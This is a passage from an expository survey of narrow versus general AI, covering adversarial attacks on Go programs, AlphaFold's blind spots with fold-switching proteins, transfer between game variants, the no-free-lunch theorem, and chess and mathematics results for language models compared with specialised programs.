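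KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points on the board. Its developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, a design that can combine information from distant points directly. It learned from self-play, reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations per move, and won two of three games against professionals.

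The original attacker had not been trained against the transformer, yet it won 2.5% of their games when the transformer ran 512 simulations per move. After further training against the transformer, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 simulations. That attacker's total training took more than four times as much compute as the transformer's. These results show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

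They also propose a standard called human robustness, which requires that a program not lose because of a blunder that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. None of the defended programs meets it. An amateur can stop these ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, and the gift attack by not giving away the stones.

### Does self-play narrow a program's experience?

Convolutional networks have been ruled out as the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If its network wrongly rates rings as safe, so does its opponent's, and the opponent rarely tries to surround one. The error therefore rarely loses a game or gets corrected.

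This explanation fits the fact that several Go programs share the weakness, but no one has tested it directly by training an equally strong Go program without self-play. It is probably also incomplete, because the nine rounds of attack gave KataGo many games with rings and it still failed on new variants. Its network therefore generalises poorly from one ring to another. Tseng and colleagues accept that the fault may lie with deep learning more broadly.

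According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Roger Penrose and others have devised chess positions that some people can solve but computers struggle with. In one of Penrose's positions, White can draw by keeping the king on white squares, but AlphaZero's network predicts a win for White and its search predicts a loss.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, retrained AlphaZero and tested it on two sets of such puzzles, with a million simulations per position. They then had other copies start some self-play games from puzzle positions, without showing them the solutions.

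| Where self-play games started | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| The normal opening position only | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Also from the puzzles themselves | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Also from a random part of the Penrose set, tested on the rest | – | 88.2% |
| Also from one Penrose position, tested on another | – | 11.8% |

The same network design and training method could solve nearly all the Penrose puzzles once its training games included them. The original program therefore lacked the right experience, and Tseng and colleagues suspect the same of Go programs. In the last two rows, as with KataGo's defences, practice helped with similar positions but much less with unfamiliar ones. The puzzles are extreme cases because people composed or collected them specifically to defeat computers.

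Zahavy and colleagues then tried to widen the program's experience without using any puzzles. They trained a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input identifying the player. One player is trained only to win. The others are also rewarded for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. Each player searches for a move separately, and a simple rule picks which player's move to use, for example the one whose search found the highest value.

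The team solved twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero, although both had played the same number of training games. Its players specialised in different openings. Choosing a player for each opening made the team 50 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, enough to score 57% against it. The best single player was 30 points stronger than AlphaZero, so some of the gain came from the training. More elaborate ways of choosing training opponents made little difference, perhaps because chess strategies rarely form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A varied team reduces the problem in chess, but nobody in these studies tested one against the ring attack in Go.

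### Proteins with two folds

AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure for each sequence, but some proteins have more than one. Fold-switching proteins rearrange their coils and sheets when conditions change, and then do a different job. Chakravarty and Porter (2025) describe several in *Fold-switching proteins*. One part of the bacterial protein RfaH is a pair of coils until RfaH binds to a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that copies it. That part then refolds into a sheet and helps the cell start making proteins. KaiB, part of the daily clock of some bacteria, takes hours to switch, and the clock stops without the switch. Biologists have characterised about 100 such proteins and estimate that up to 4 or 5% of all proteins may switch folds.

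Porter's group at the US National Institutes of Health tested several versions of AlphaFold on 92 fold-switching proteins whose two structures were both probably in its training data. The tests, which produced about 300,000 structures, included AlphaFold 3 with the proteins' binding partners and methods designed to make AlphaFold 2's predictions more varied. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024), in *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction*, report that AlphaFold found both folds for only 35% of the proteins. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, add that it succeeded for one of seven proteins outside the training data.

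Seven proteins are too few to show a difference on their own, because a method that succeeded 35% of the time would get at most one of seven right in about 23% of such tests. The argument that AlphaFold relies on memorised structures therefore depends on other evidence.

### Memorised structures

The related sequences for RfaH contain a strong signal for the sheet form, but AlphaFold 2 predicts the coiled form, which was probably in its training data. Bryant and Noé made a program called CFold by retraining AlphaFold 2's design on a set of structures that left out alternative forms. Given the same sequences, CFold predicts the sheet. This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2's prediction came from a structure it had seen in training.

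In other tests, AlphaFold 2 predicted some alternative folds in one pass from a single sequence. Without related proteins to compare, it had no co-evolutionary data, so it must have relied on something it had learned in training.

CFold, which uses AlphaFold's design, predicted 57% of the alternative structures missing from its training data, so the design can do more than reproduce structures it was trained on. Most of the structures it predicted involved small or moderate changes, such as two parts of a protein moving relative to each other, but it failed systematically on fold-switching proteins.

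Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that co-evolution plays a larger role. They sorted related sequences into 345 clusters and gave AlphaFold 2 one cluster at a time. For 12 clusters, it predicted a known form of RfaH or of another fold-switching protein, Mad2, at least half the time. When they shuffled the columns of those clusters, which should destroy the co-evolution signal, it succeeded less often. They concluded that AlphaFold was using this signal.

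Lee and Porter reply that the issue is whether AlphaFold needs to have had the alternative structure in its training data. They gave the same 12 clusters to CFold and generated 1,200 structures, none of which matched the experiments. The two findings are compatible. The clusters may contain enough information for AlphaFold 2 to recover a structure from its training data, but too little for CFold to predict a new one. That would make AlphaFold a poor tool for discovering fold-switching proteins, even if it can reproduce some known ones.

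The same reliance on familiar structures causes errors in proteins that do not switch between shapes. BCCIP, a human protein involved in DNA repair, comes in two versions that share about 80% of their sequence but fold very differently. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predict the common version correctly but, with high confidence, give the rarer version the same shape. The rarer version's structure was released in 2023, too late for either program's training data. Both programs make a similar mistake with pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of an immune protein, by predicting that it folds like the finished protein.

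### Altered binding sites

If AlphaFold 3 and similar programs have learned the physics of how a small molecule binds to a protein, their predictions should change when the binding site changes. Researchers have tested this by altering the amino acids that line the site so that the molecule should no longer bind there. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) cites studies in which the programs still put the molecule in its usual place. Lee and Porter likewise describe AlphaFold 3 as confidently placing molecules in the same spot whatever the protein's sequence.

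Many drugs bind at a protein's main working site, while others bind elsewhere and control the protein from there. The programs sometimes place the second kind of drug in the main site, where most known molecules bind. They can also place a drug correctly but predict the shape the protein has without it.

Hasyim concludes from this research that successful predictions generally depend on similarity to the training data. Predictions for complexes of several proteins can go wrong in the same way. For MP20, a protein in the lens of the eye, AlphaFold arranges the copies side by side, as in a known relative, but experiments show them stacked, an arrangement that no structure in the Protein Data Bank had. There are exceptions. One evaluation found that these programs can predict some hidden pockets, which open only when a suitable molecule binds.

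Hasyim's own experiment on Boltz-2, an open diffusion model similar to AlphaFold 3, also found a mixture of learned physics and memorisation. A shape with probability *p* turns up about once in 1/*p* predictions, so finding a one-in-a-million shape would take about a million predictions.

To find rare protein shapes faster, Hasyim took a finished Boltz-2 run, changed the noise from some step onwards and reran the rest. The method favours shapes it has seldom produced, and a later correction recovers the probability that Boltz-2 gives each shape. In EF-Tu, a bacterial protein with compact, half-open and open forms, the parts moved much as they do in measured structures. But across the proteins tested, Boltz-2 gave too much probability to shapes close to those in its training data. It had apparently learned some physically sensible movements but not how often proteins make them.

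### Confidence scores and wider sampling

AlphaFold's confidence score can alert users to many of its errors. On ordinary proteins, the score tracks accuracy fairly well, and many of the wrong predictions of alternative folds have low scores. A biologist who ignores low-confidence regions will avoid many mistakes.

AlphaFold 2's confidence score is much less helpful with fold-switching proteins. Chakravarty and colleagues found that the model tended to give lower confidence to correct but unusual structures, and higher confidence to some structures that no experiment had observed. For BCCIP, a user who relied on the score would accept the wrong structure.

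Another remedy is to make AlphaFold produce more varied predictions by weakening the signal for the usual structure. Some methods give it only a few of the related sequences, and others mask columns in the alignment of those sequences. Researchers who masked columns recovered alternative forms of several proteins that carry molecules across cell membranes. Others used smaller alignments to predict different forms of Abl kinase, a protein that drives some leukaemias, and reported over 80% accuracy against laboratory measurements. CF-random, a method from Porter's group, uses very small random samples of sequences and found more fold switches than earlier AlphaFold-based methods.

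These methods can produce a correct alternative without showing which prediction is correct. In Porter's tests of two such methods, 30 to 49% of the predictions matched neither known fold. Some of those might be real structures that nobody has measured, but only an experiment could confirm that. CF-random also relies partly on structures in AlphaFold's training data, so it helps less with new folds. No sampling method that Lee and Porter tried produced the right structure for pro-interleukin-18.

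The sequences may contain more information than AlphaFold uses. Porter's group found co-evolution signals for both folds in 56 fold-switching proteins, so better programs might predict more of these folds without new laboratory structures.

### Gaps in games and gaps in measurements

The Go programs' training data has gaps because of how the programs choose moves, while the gaps in AlphaFold's come from the limits of what biologists have managed to measure. The Protein Data Bank contains more of the proteins that are easy to purify, and X-ray crystallography usually captures a protein's most stable form. Once someone has found a gap in Go or chess, more self-play can fill it, but finding all the variants is hard. Biologists may already suspect that a protein has a second fold, but they still need laboratory experiments to determine its structure.

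The failures also differ in how often users will meet them. A Go player who knows the ring attack can use it in every game. No one is choosing proteins to exploit AlphaFold's weaknesses, so its average accuracy is a reasonable guide for someone studying ordinary proteins. It is a worse guide for drug designers, who often want molecules and binding sites unlike any already known. AlphaFold's errors are also harder to notice than KataGo's, which show up within the same game. A wrong protein structure can go undetected until someone measures the real one.

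## Why the skill does not carry over to other tasks

An AlphaZero-style program that has learned to play Hex on an 11 × 11 board can fail for a different reason each time the task changes. Suppose its owner first enlarges the board to 13 × 13, then goes back to 11 × 11 but makes the player who connects their two sides lose, and finally switches to chess. The program's inputs and outputs may not fit the new game, its training may have rewarded the wrong result, or the new positions may be unlike any it trained on. Retraining may also make it lose its old skill.

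Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, ran the first two steps and something close to the third. They trained a separate network for 20 hours on each of several dozen games and variants. A network trained on one game then played 300 games of another against the network trained on that game, with each side running 800 search simulations per move. They repeated the matches after training the transferred network for 20 more hours on the new game.

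### A larger board

A Hex network with 121 move outputs, one for each cell of an 11 × 11 board, cannot give probabilities to the other 48 cells of a 13 × 13 board, however well it has learned the game. Soemers and colleagues point out that networks of this kind commonly end in layers that fit only one board size. Similarly, AlphaZero's chess network can give probabilities only to chess moves, so it cannot output a Go move or a word. AlphaFold 2 can output only the positions of a protein's atoms.

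Engineers can remove the board-size limit by changing the network's design. Soemers and colleagues used a fully convolutional network, which applies the same weights around every cell and so works on a board of any size. The network pools the numbers from all the cells to get a single value for the position.

With this design, the 11 × 11 network won every game on the 13 × 13 board. This result is less impressive because games on larger boards take longer, so the 13 × 13 network got through less training in its 20 hours. The 13 × 13 network lost every game on the 11 × 11 board. Across the types of game tested, networks that moved to a smaller board usually won fewer than half their games, but often won some.

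No training game included a position from the larger 13 × 13 Hex board, so training never corrected the network's outputs for one. Those outputs were still useful because the network's design treats a local pattern the same way wherever it appears, which suits Hex. The same design did much worse when the shape of the cells changed. In Breakthrough, a game in which players try to get a piece to the far side of the board, a network trained on an 8 × 8 board with square cells won at most 3% of its games on boards with hexagonal cells.

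### A reversed rule

Misère Hex reverses the winning rule of Hex but keeps the same board, stones and legal moves. The 11 × 11 network's inputs and outputs therefore still fit, but it lost every game.

The network had learned to predict results in games where both players try to connect. Its input includes the position but not the winning rule, so it gives the same policy and value whether the players are trying to connect or to avoid connecting. The search did use the new rule, because the simulator returned the correct winner, but this helped only when a line of play reached the end of the game. Flipping the sign of the network's value would not fix the problem, because that value predicts the result when both players keep trying to connect.

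After 20 more hours of training on misère Hex, the network won 98% of its games. Some of its earlier learning probably remained useful, such as how to tell which stones will end up connected. However, it had trained for 40 hours in total, while its opponent had trained for only 20. Earlier training can also do harm. A network that started on 19 × 19 Hex won only 3% of its misère games after the same retraining.

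Smaller rule changes can also make a network's knowledge out of date. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues worked with former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik to train AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine chess variants, using the same settings. They didn't test whether a network trained on ordinary chess could play the variants, but they measured how the value of the pieces changed. For each variant, they fitted a simple formula that predicts the result of a game from how many more pieces of each kind one side has. This table gives some of the values, with a pawn worth 1.

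| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Pawns can always advance one or two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

A knight is worth about 3.05 pawns in ordinary chess, so giving one up for two pawns loses about one pawn. If pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth only about 1.80 pawns, and the same trade gains about 0.20 of a pawn. A network trained on ordinary chess would probably still turn down many such trades.

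A ban on castling changes the piece values much less, but it removes some important openings. In ordinary chess, AlphaZero strongly prefers to answer White's king-pawn opening with the Berlin Defence, in which White's main reply is to castle. New rules can also make an opening much worse. When pawns could move sideways, White won every game in a small sample that began with the Chigorin Defence, which is somewhat inferior but playable in ordinary chess.

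### A different game

A network that plays Hex shares almost no inputs or outputs with one that plays chess. A Hex player places identical stones on empty cells, while a chess player moves six kinds of piece from one square to another. To reuse a network trained on one game for the other, someone has to decide which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the new game, and many parts will have no counterpart.

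Soemers and colleagues made these matches with general rules written for Ludii, a system that describes a large library of board games in one language. For instance, the input for the first player's stones in Hex corresponds to the input for the first player's stones in Go. If the pieces in two games have different names, the method compares the descriptions of how they move. It copies the weights for matching inputs and outputs, and sets the other weights to zero when the network plays without further training.

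The experiments did not include transferring a Hex network to chess. Even between related games, most transferred networks won almost no games without further training. The table includes some of the exceptions.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wins without further training | Wins after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Connect6 (six in a row) | 37% | 95% |
| Connect6 | Gomoku | 2% | 53% |
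| Minishogi (5 × 5 board) | Shogi (9 × 9 board) | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi | Minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11 × 11 | Hex, 11 × 11 | 0% | 6% |

The 97% for shogi is probably due more to a weak opponent than to successful transfer. A network trained on Hasami Shogi, a much simpler game with one kind of piece, also won 53% of its shogi games without further training. The network trained on shogi itself had probably learned little in 20 hours.

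The last row is unreliable too. In a second set of runs, the researchers adjusted the networks to be equal in size. This should have made no difference to this pair, but its result rose from 6% to 42%, so single results from this experiment can vary a lot by chance.

*Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2024), a later summary of the work, covers 150 pairs of variants, with transfer tested in both directions. It reports that many transfers between variants of the same game succeeded, but in some cases starting from another variant's network made the final player worse.

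### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some writers explain narrowness with the "no free lunch" theorem. The version for optimisation methods came up earlier in the debate over whether humans are general. David Wolpert proved a version for supervised learning in 1996. For problems with two possible labels, it can be stated as follows:

A learner sees the labels, each 0 or 1, of some inputs in a finite set and predicts the rest. Whatever method it uses, its accuracy on the unseen inputs is exactly 50% when averaged equally over all possible labellings of the set.

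Suppose two learners see the labels of positions A and B on an 11 × 11 board and must predict the label of position C on a 13 × 13 board. A label of 1 means that the player to move wins. One learner gives C the same label as B, and the other gives it the opposite label.

| A (seen) | B (seen) | C (unseen) | Same as B | Opposite of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
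| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight cases. The same proof works for any number of inputs. Every labelling can be paired with another that differs only at one unseen input. The learner sees the same training labels in both, so it makes the same prediction for that input and is right in only one of them.

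Chollet's objection to the optimisation version applies here too, since almost all labellings have no pattern and real problems usually do. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues put numbers on the difference. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity K, the same shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. For a random string *x* of *n* bits,

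P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1 − k).

Therefore, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2⁻¹⁹, or about one in 524,000. Real data usually compresses by far more than 20 bits.

Goldblum and colleagues also argue that neural networks favour simple patterns, even in subjects they were not designed for. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on these images. The network predicted well, even though neighbouring pixels had no meaningful connection.

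In another test, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 number sequences produced by simple formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula became more complex. Even language models with random weights favoured simple, repetitive sequences. A single learner can therefore do well on many real problems if those problems also have simple patterns.

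The theorem shows that training data alone cannot determine the right answer for an unseen case, so every learner needs some assumption, such as the convolutional network's assumption that local patterns mean the same thing everywhere on the board. It doesn't show that a program good at Hex must be bad at chess. AlphaZero's method would do no better than guessing even at Hex if its results were averaged over all possible labellings of unseen positions. The method works because the labels in real Hex follow a pattern.

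It also doesn't explain why the Hex network fails at misère Hex. Regular and misère Hex both have short rules, and the same method can learn either one. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between a problem that a learner cannot learn and a test case on which a trained model fails, and the Hex network's failure is the second kind.

### Chess-trained language models

A language model can write any chess move as text, but its training data can still limit it to one kind of chess task. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained three versions of KinGPT, a small language model with 25 million weights, to name the best move in a chess position. Tang then tested them and ChessGPT, an older model with 3 billion weights, on 300 checkmate puzzles with 600 positions in total.

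| Model | Training data | Best move found | Legal move given |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT | 13.3 million puzzle positions | 82% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT | 55,000 positions from games between chess engines | 2% | 28% |
| KinGPT | both | 85% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT-Base | chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites | 28% | 84% |

Tang concludes that a model can score well on chess puzzles by matching patterns, without a wider understanding of chess. KinGPT was trained only to pick moves, yet it beat a model more than 100 times its size. It also found the best first move in 70% of its puzzles, compared with 54% for C1-4B, a newer chess model with 4 billion weights, although the two models were tested on different samples of puzzles.

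The version trained on engine games may have done poorly on puzzles simply because it had too little data, not because skill at ordinary chess positions does not carry over. It had about 244 times fewer positions to learn from and gave a legal move only 28% of the time. Tang tested the models only on puzzles, so the results don't show how well the puzzle-trained model would play a full game.

Changes in wording also affected the older models. Telling them how many moves it would take to force checkmate raised OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20% but lowered RedPajama's from 19% to 3%, though both are general models of similar size trained on the same text. A person who knew the rules would not start making illegal moves because of such a hint. ChessGPT's developers had reported that the same hint raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, while Tang found a rise of less than three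 percentage points on a different set of puzzles.

### One network for several tasks

If the Hex program's owner retrains it on misère Hex, it will probably get worse at ordinary Hex. Retraining changes the weights that held the old skill, and nothing in the new training preserves that skill. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Training on both games at once doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the same position leads to a win (+1) in Hex and a loss (−1) in misère Hex, and the two games are equally common in training. If the network outputs the value *v*, its average squared error is

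½(1 − v)² + ½(−1 − v)² = 1 + v².

The error is smallest at *v* = 0, which is wrong for both games. An extra input that identifies the game removes the contradiction, but the two games still share weights, so an update that improves play in one may worsen it in the other.

The three main ways to reduce forgetting are to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, reserve some weights for each task, or keep mixing old examples into the new training. Training on one task can also improve performance on another when the two have a common structure. Goldfeder and colleagues emphasise negative transfer, where learning tasks together harms performance because they need the same limited capacity in the network. They note that some large models send each input to a specialised subset of their weights, and take this as a sign that specialisation works better. But such a model can still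 perform many tasks, so this supports specialised parts within a model, not necessarily narrow systems.

DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids interference by training a separate network for each task. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the results of its actions. With the same settings, it learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, control of simulated robots and the video game Minecraft. This shows that its training method is general, though each network it produces is still narrow.

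In 2022, DeepMind's Gato used one network with 1.2 billion weights for 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, describe images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It converted text, images and actions into a common sequence of tokens, so every task could use the same input and output format. It learned mostly by imitating the recorded actions of specialised programs, and on more than 450 tasks it scored at least half as well as the expert it had copied.

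Gato shows that one network can learn many skills, but not that each skill improves the others. Its developers tested whether its earlier training helped it learn new tasks, and found that it helped with some but not with the Atari game Boxing.

Shared training showed clearer benefits in later work on robots. In the Open X-Embodiment project (2023), researchers pooled data from many kinds of robot and trained a network on it. In laboratories with little data of their own, this network succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratory's own method. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the network did no better than one trained on that laboratory's data alone, but a much larger network trained on the pooled data did. Shared training therefore seems to help most when data for the task is scarce or the network has spare capacity.

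### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

A network that can play only chess may still contain knowledge that is useful elsewhere. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes between its input and output. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player has both bishops, to more complex ones, such as king safety or Stockfish's overall score for a position.

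They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each of the network's 20 main layers produced. For each concept and layer, they fitted a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of a small selection of these numbers. They then tested it on new positions. For concepts with a numerical score, they measured its accuracy as

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error from always guessing the average).

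A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. As controls, the researchers also tried to predict each concept directly from the board input and to predict random numbers from the network's layers.

For Stockfish's overall score, r² passed 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 training steps. Many other concepts began to appear after about 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. Early in training, AlphaZero's value estimates depended mainly on which side had more pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important later.

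Probes could also predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without its search. The probes were much worse at predicting some pawn-related concepts.

A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that it uses this information to choose moves. The probe may also have detected something that usually occurs alongside the concept. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Even if the network uses a concept such as mobility, which matters in many board games, it computes mobility from chess pieces and uses the result only to produce outputs for chess.

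People can sometimes extract knowledge from the network and use it themselves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers compared AlphaZero's games with human games and found features that appeared only in AlphaZero's. They also used earlier versions of its network to select complex positions, then extracted possible concepts from those positions. They kept a concept only if it was new and another AI program could learn it from examples.

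Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried again with new positions. All four improved, though four players are too few to estimate how much others would benefit. The researchers also noted that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions on the assumption that both sides will play perfectly, while a grandmaster may choose a move because a human opponent will find it hard to answer.

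## Whether general models overtake specialised ones

General models can compete with specialised programs in those programs' own domains. A language model can write essays and can also play chess, the only thing AlphaZero's chess network can do. In late 2026, specialised programs still led in chess and protein structure prediction, while general models led in mathematics.

### The argument that specialists must win

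Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialised systems will stay ahead however good general models become:

1. Every system has limited capacity, data and computing power.
2. A system that spends all of these on one task can get further with it than a system that spreads them over many.
3. Training on unrelated tasks can also make a network worse at each of them.
4. Specialists can use the same technical advances as general models, so progress does not close the gap.
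5. A specialist should therefore beat a generalist at the specialist's own task.

They find the same pattern in biology, where an organism that can live in many habitats never has the ideal traits for any one of them. Similarly, they expect a system that has to "fold proteins and fold laundry" to predict protein structures less well than one that does nothing else. But they allow that a general system could keep up if part of it specialises, for example if it sends protein questions to a dedicated section of its network.

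Goldfeder and colleagues accept the case for general methods in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but they separate what designers know about a domain from whether a system concentrates on it. As compute grows, they expect designers to need less knowledge of proteins, but they think a system will still benefit from training only on proteins. SimpleFold fits this description because it has a general-purpose design and was trained only on protein data.

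The second step of the argument depends on both systems having the same resources, which they rarely do. Training the language model Grok 4 took nearly 70,000 times as much compute as training AlphaFold 2. If that compute had been divided equally among 10,000 unrelated tasks, each would still have received about seven times as much as AlphaFold 2 did. A generalist can therefore use more compute on a specialist's task than the specialist does, although compute cannot replace missing laboratory data.

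The exception also makes the conclusion hard to test. If a general model beats every specialist, a defender of the argument can say that some part of the model must have specialised. It is easier to test whether separately built narrow systems outperform general models from the same period.

### Chess

At the end of 2025, most language models could barely finish a game of chess. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. The only models that scored above 50% were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, while the other models won 0.7% and lost 72% through errors such as repeatedly giving invalid moves.

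Kolasani and colleagues then tested the better models against a chess engine with adjustable strength. OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, did best, with a rating of about 758 on a scale derived from chess.com, slightly above the average player there.

By October 2026, general models were much stronger at chess, but a small model trained for chess was stronger still. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN from two existing networks. The first reads the board and comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open engine that uses AlphaZero's method. The second is a small general language model. Extra layers let the language model use what the Leela network computes about a position.

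The researchers first trained these layers on questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained QUEEN on several thousand explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's general models. At this point QUEEN's rating was 1,782. Seven rounds of further training raised it to 2,697. Each round worked like this:

1. QUEEN suggests three promising moves in a position and analyses the position after each.
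2. Another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position.
3. The researchers use Stockfish to compare the new line of play with QUEEN's first suggestion, and discard the explanation if the new line is worse.
4. QUEEN trains to give the merged explanation directly.

As in AlphaZero's training, the network learns to reproduce the results of a search without doing the search.

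The frontier models in this test were GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. QUEEN's rating was 496 points above that of the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, enough to score about 95% against it. Each model played only 32 games, against eight engines of known strength. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) puts the margin of error for 100 games at about 70 points, which implies roughly 120 for 32 games, much less than QUEEN's lead.

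Newer general models have narrowed the gap. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) rated 39 models that played one another on Game Arena, a platform for contests between language models. They set the weakest model's chess rating to 0, so only the differences between ratings in the same column of this table are meaningful.

| Player | Lichess scale (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Game Arena scale (Plomecka and colleagues) |
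|---|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 | – |
| QUEEN | 2,697 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 1,648 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 1,437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 | 1,315 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 1,315 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 | 1,134 |
| o3 | – | 931 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,822 | 701 |

Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 98% against o3, so general models have improved quickly. It leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 333 points on the Game Arena scale. The same lead on the Lichess scale would put it at about 2,530, still below QUEEN. Its true rating is probably lower, because gaps between the same models are wider on the Game Arena scale, where Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Luna by 614 points, compared with 379 on the Lichess scale. One developer's website, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, lists GPT-6 Astra at about 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at about 1,867, though the second figure comes from just 11 games.

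Chess engines are far ahead of all these models. Badanin describes engines with search as far stronger than any model without it. In QUEEN's test, Stockfish had a rating of 2,838 when it could examine only 3,000 positions per move. At the speed it ran in its match against AlphaZero, examining that many would take a twenty-thousandth of a second. Language models instead rely on pattern recognition to narrow down the moves they consider, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

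The engines are also still improving. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network of about the same size as the old one made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger. With such networks, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer-chess cup and won two other events.

Search is only part of the difference, because the Leela network inside QUEEN plays better than QUEEN even without search. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting an expert network's knowledge into words. When they removed the Leela network and described the board in text instead, QUEEN's rating after the first stage of training fell from 1,782 to 514, the same as for a rival model that lost all 32 games. QUEEN's chess skill therefore depends heavily on a dedicated chess network, so it fits the exception that Goldfeder and colleagues allow.

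General models also seem to have a less reliable grasp of the board. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six of them to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, then turned each board by 180 degrees and asked again. Without pawns, turning the board does not change who is winning. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often declared the turned positions illegal. Engines can be inconsistent too, but Stockfish becomes much more consistent when it searches deeper. The six models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

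Illegal moves are another sign of this weakness. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models from February 2026 and had them retry after an illegal or badly written move. The best needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while the weakest needed more than five and often more than ten. Most of the weaker models' retries came in the second half of the game, perhaps because they had memorised standard openings.

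A general model's strength can also vary greatly from one game to another. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess in that study but eighth of ten in poker, where it lost money overall. In the later ratings by Plomecka and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon led in chess and in the combined ranking but came last of the 39 models in another game.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, general models overtook specialised ones within a year. Two specialised DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis reports that an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode of Google's general model Gemini, reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. In 2026, general models proved conjectures that had been open for many years.

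This is strong evidence against the claim that specialists must lead in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a system with Gemini's resources, trained only on mathematics, would do even better. But that assumes the rest of Gemini's training adds little to its mathematical ability. It may add a lot, because mathematicians write their problems and proofs largely in ordinary language, and a proof in one field may need an idea from another.

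A general model can also take a problem as its author wrote it. AlphaProof can attempt only problems that someone has translated into Lean.

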